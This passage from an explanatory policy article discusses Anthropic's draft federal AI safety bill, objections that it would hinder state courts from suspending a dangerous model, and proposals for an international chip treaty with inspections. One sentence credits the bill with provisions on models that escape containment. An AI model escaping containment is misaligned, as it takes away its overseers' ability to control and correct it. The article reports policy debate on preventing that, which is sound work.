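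Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July that would set standards for evaluators. Both bills would override state laws on advanced AI, but Anthropic's would also keep state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argues that this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. He also objects that a judge would have to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it on sale.

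Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. There is also a reasonable case for making the government go to court, because Anthropic, after its dispute with the Department of War, has cause to fear a regulator that can ban a product on its own authority. But a law could guard against this by letting companies appeal a ban quickly to a judge, without making the government prove imminent disaster before it acts.

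Anthropic told Politico that these were sensible policies it had been advocating since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After the criticism, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

### A treaty with inspectors

National rules can't stop a company in another country from training a model they forbid. An international agreement could, if enough countries with advanced chips joined. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", one of the proposals in Hatz's review, borrows from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Member countries would regulate their own advanced AI, share the benefits widely and together restrict chip sales to countries that didn't join. Other researchers have revived the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of putting the most dangerous work under international control.

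The Baruch Plan's failure is a warning to both. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, argue that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. In their view, the Nonproliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. They doubt that governments will agree on AI until those governments share some idea of what a stable balance would look like.

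China could object to a chip treaty for much the same reason that the Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan. The United States and its allies control most of the supply chain and would start with the lead, while China would have to open its data centres and stop trying to catch up. American negotiators could offer to relax export controls in exchange for inspections. But that offer will lose value as China learns to make better chips of its own, and inspectors would have to rely on the Chinese government to tell them how many of those chips exist.
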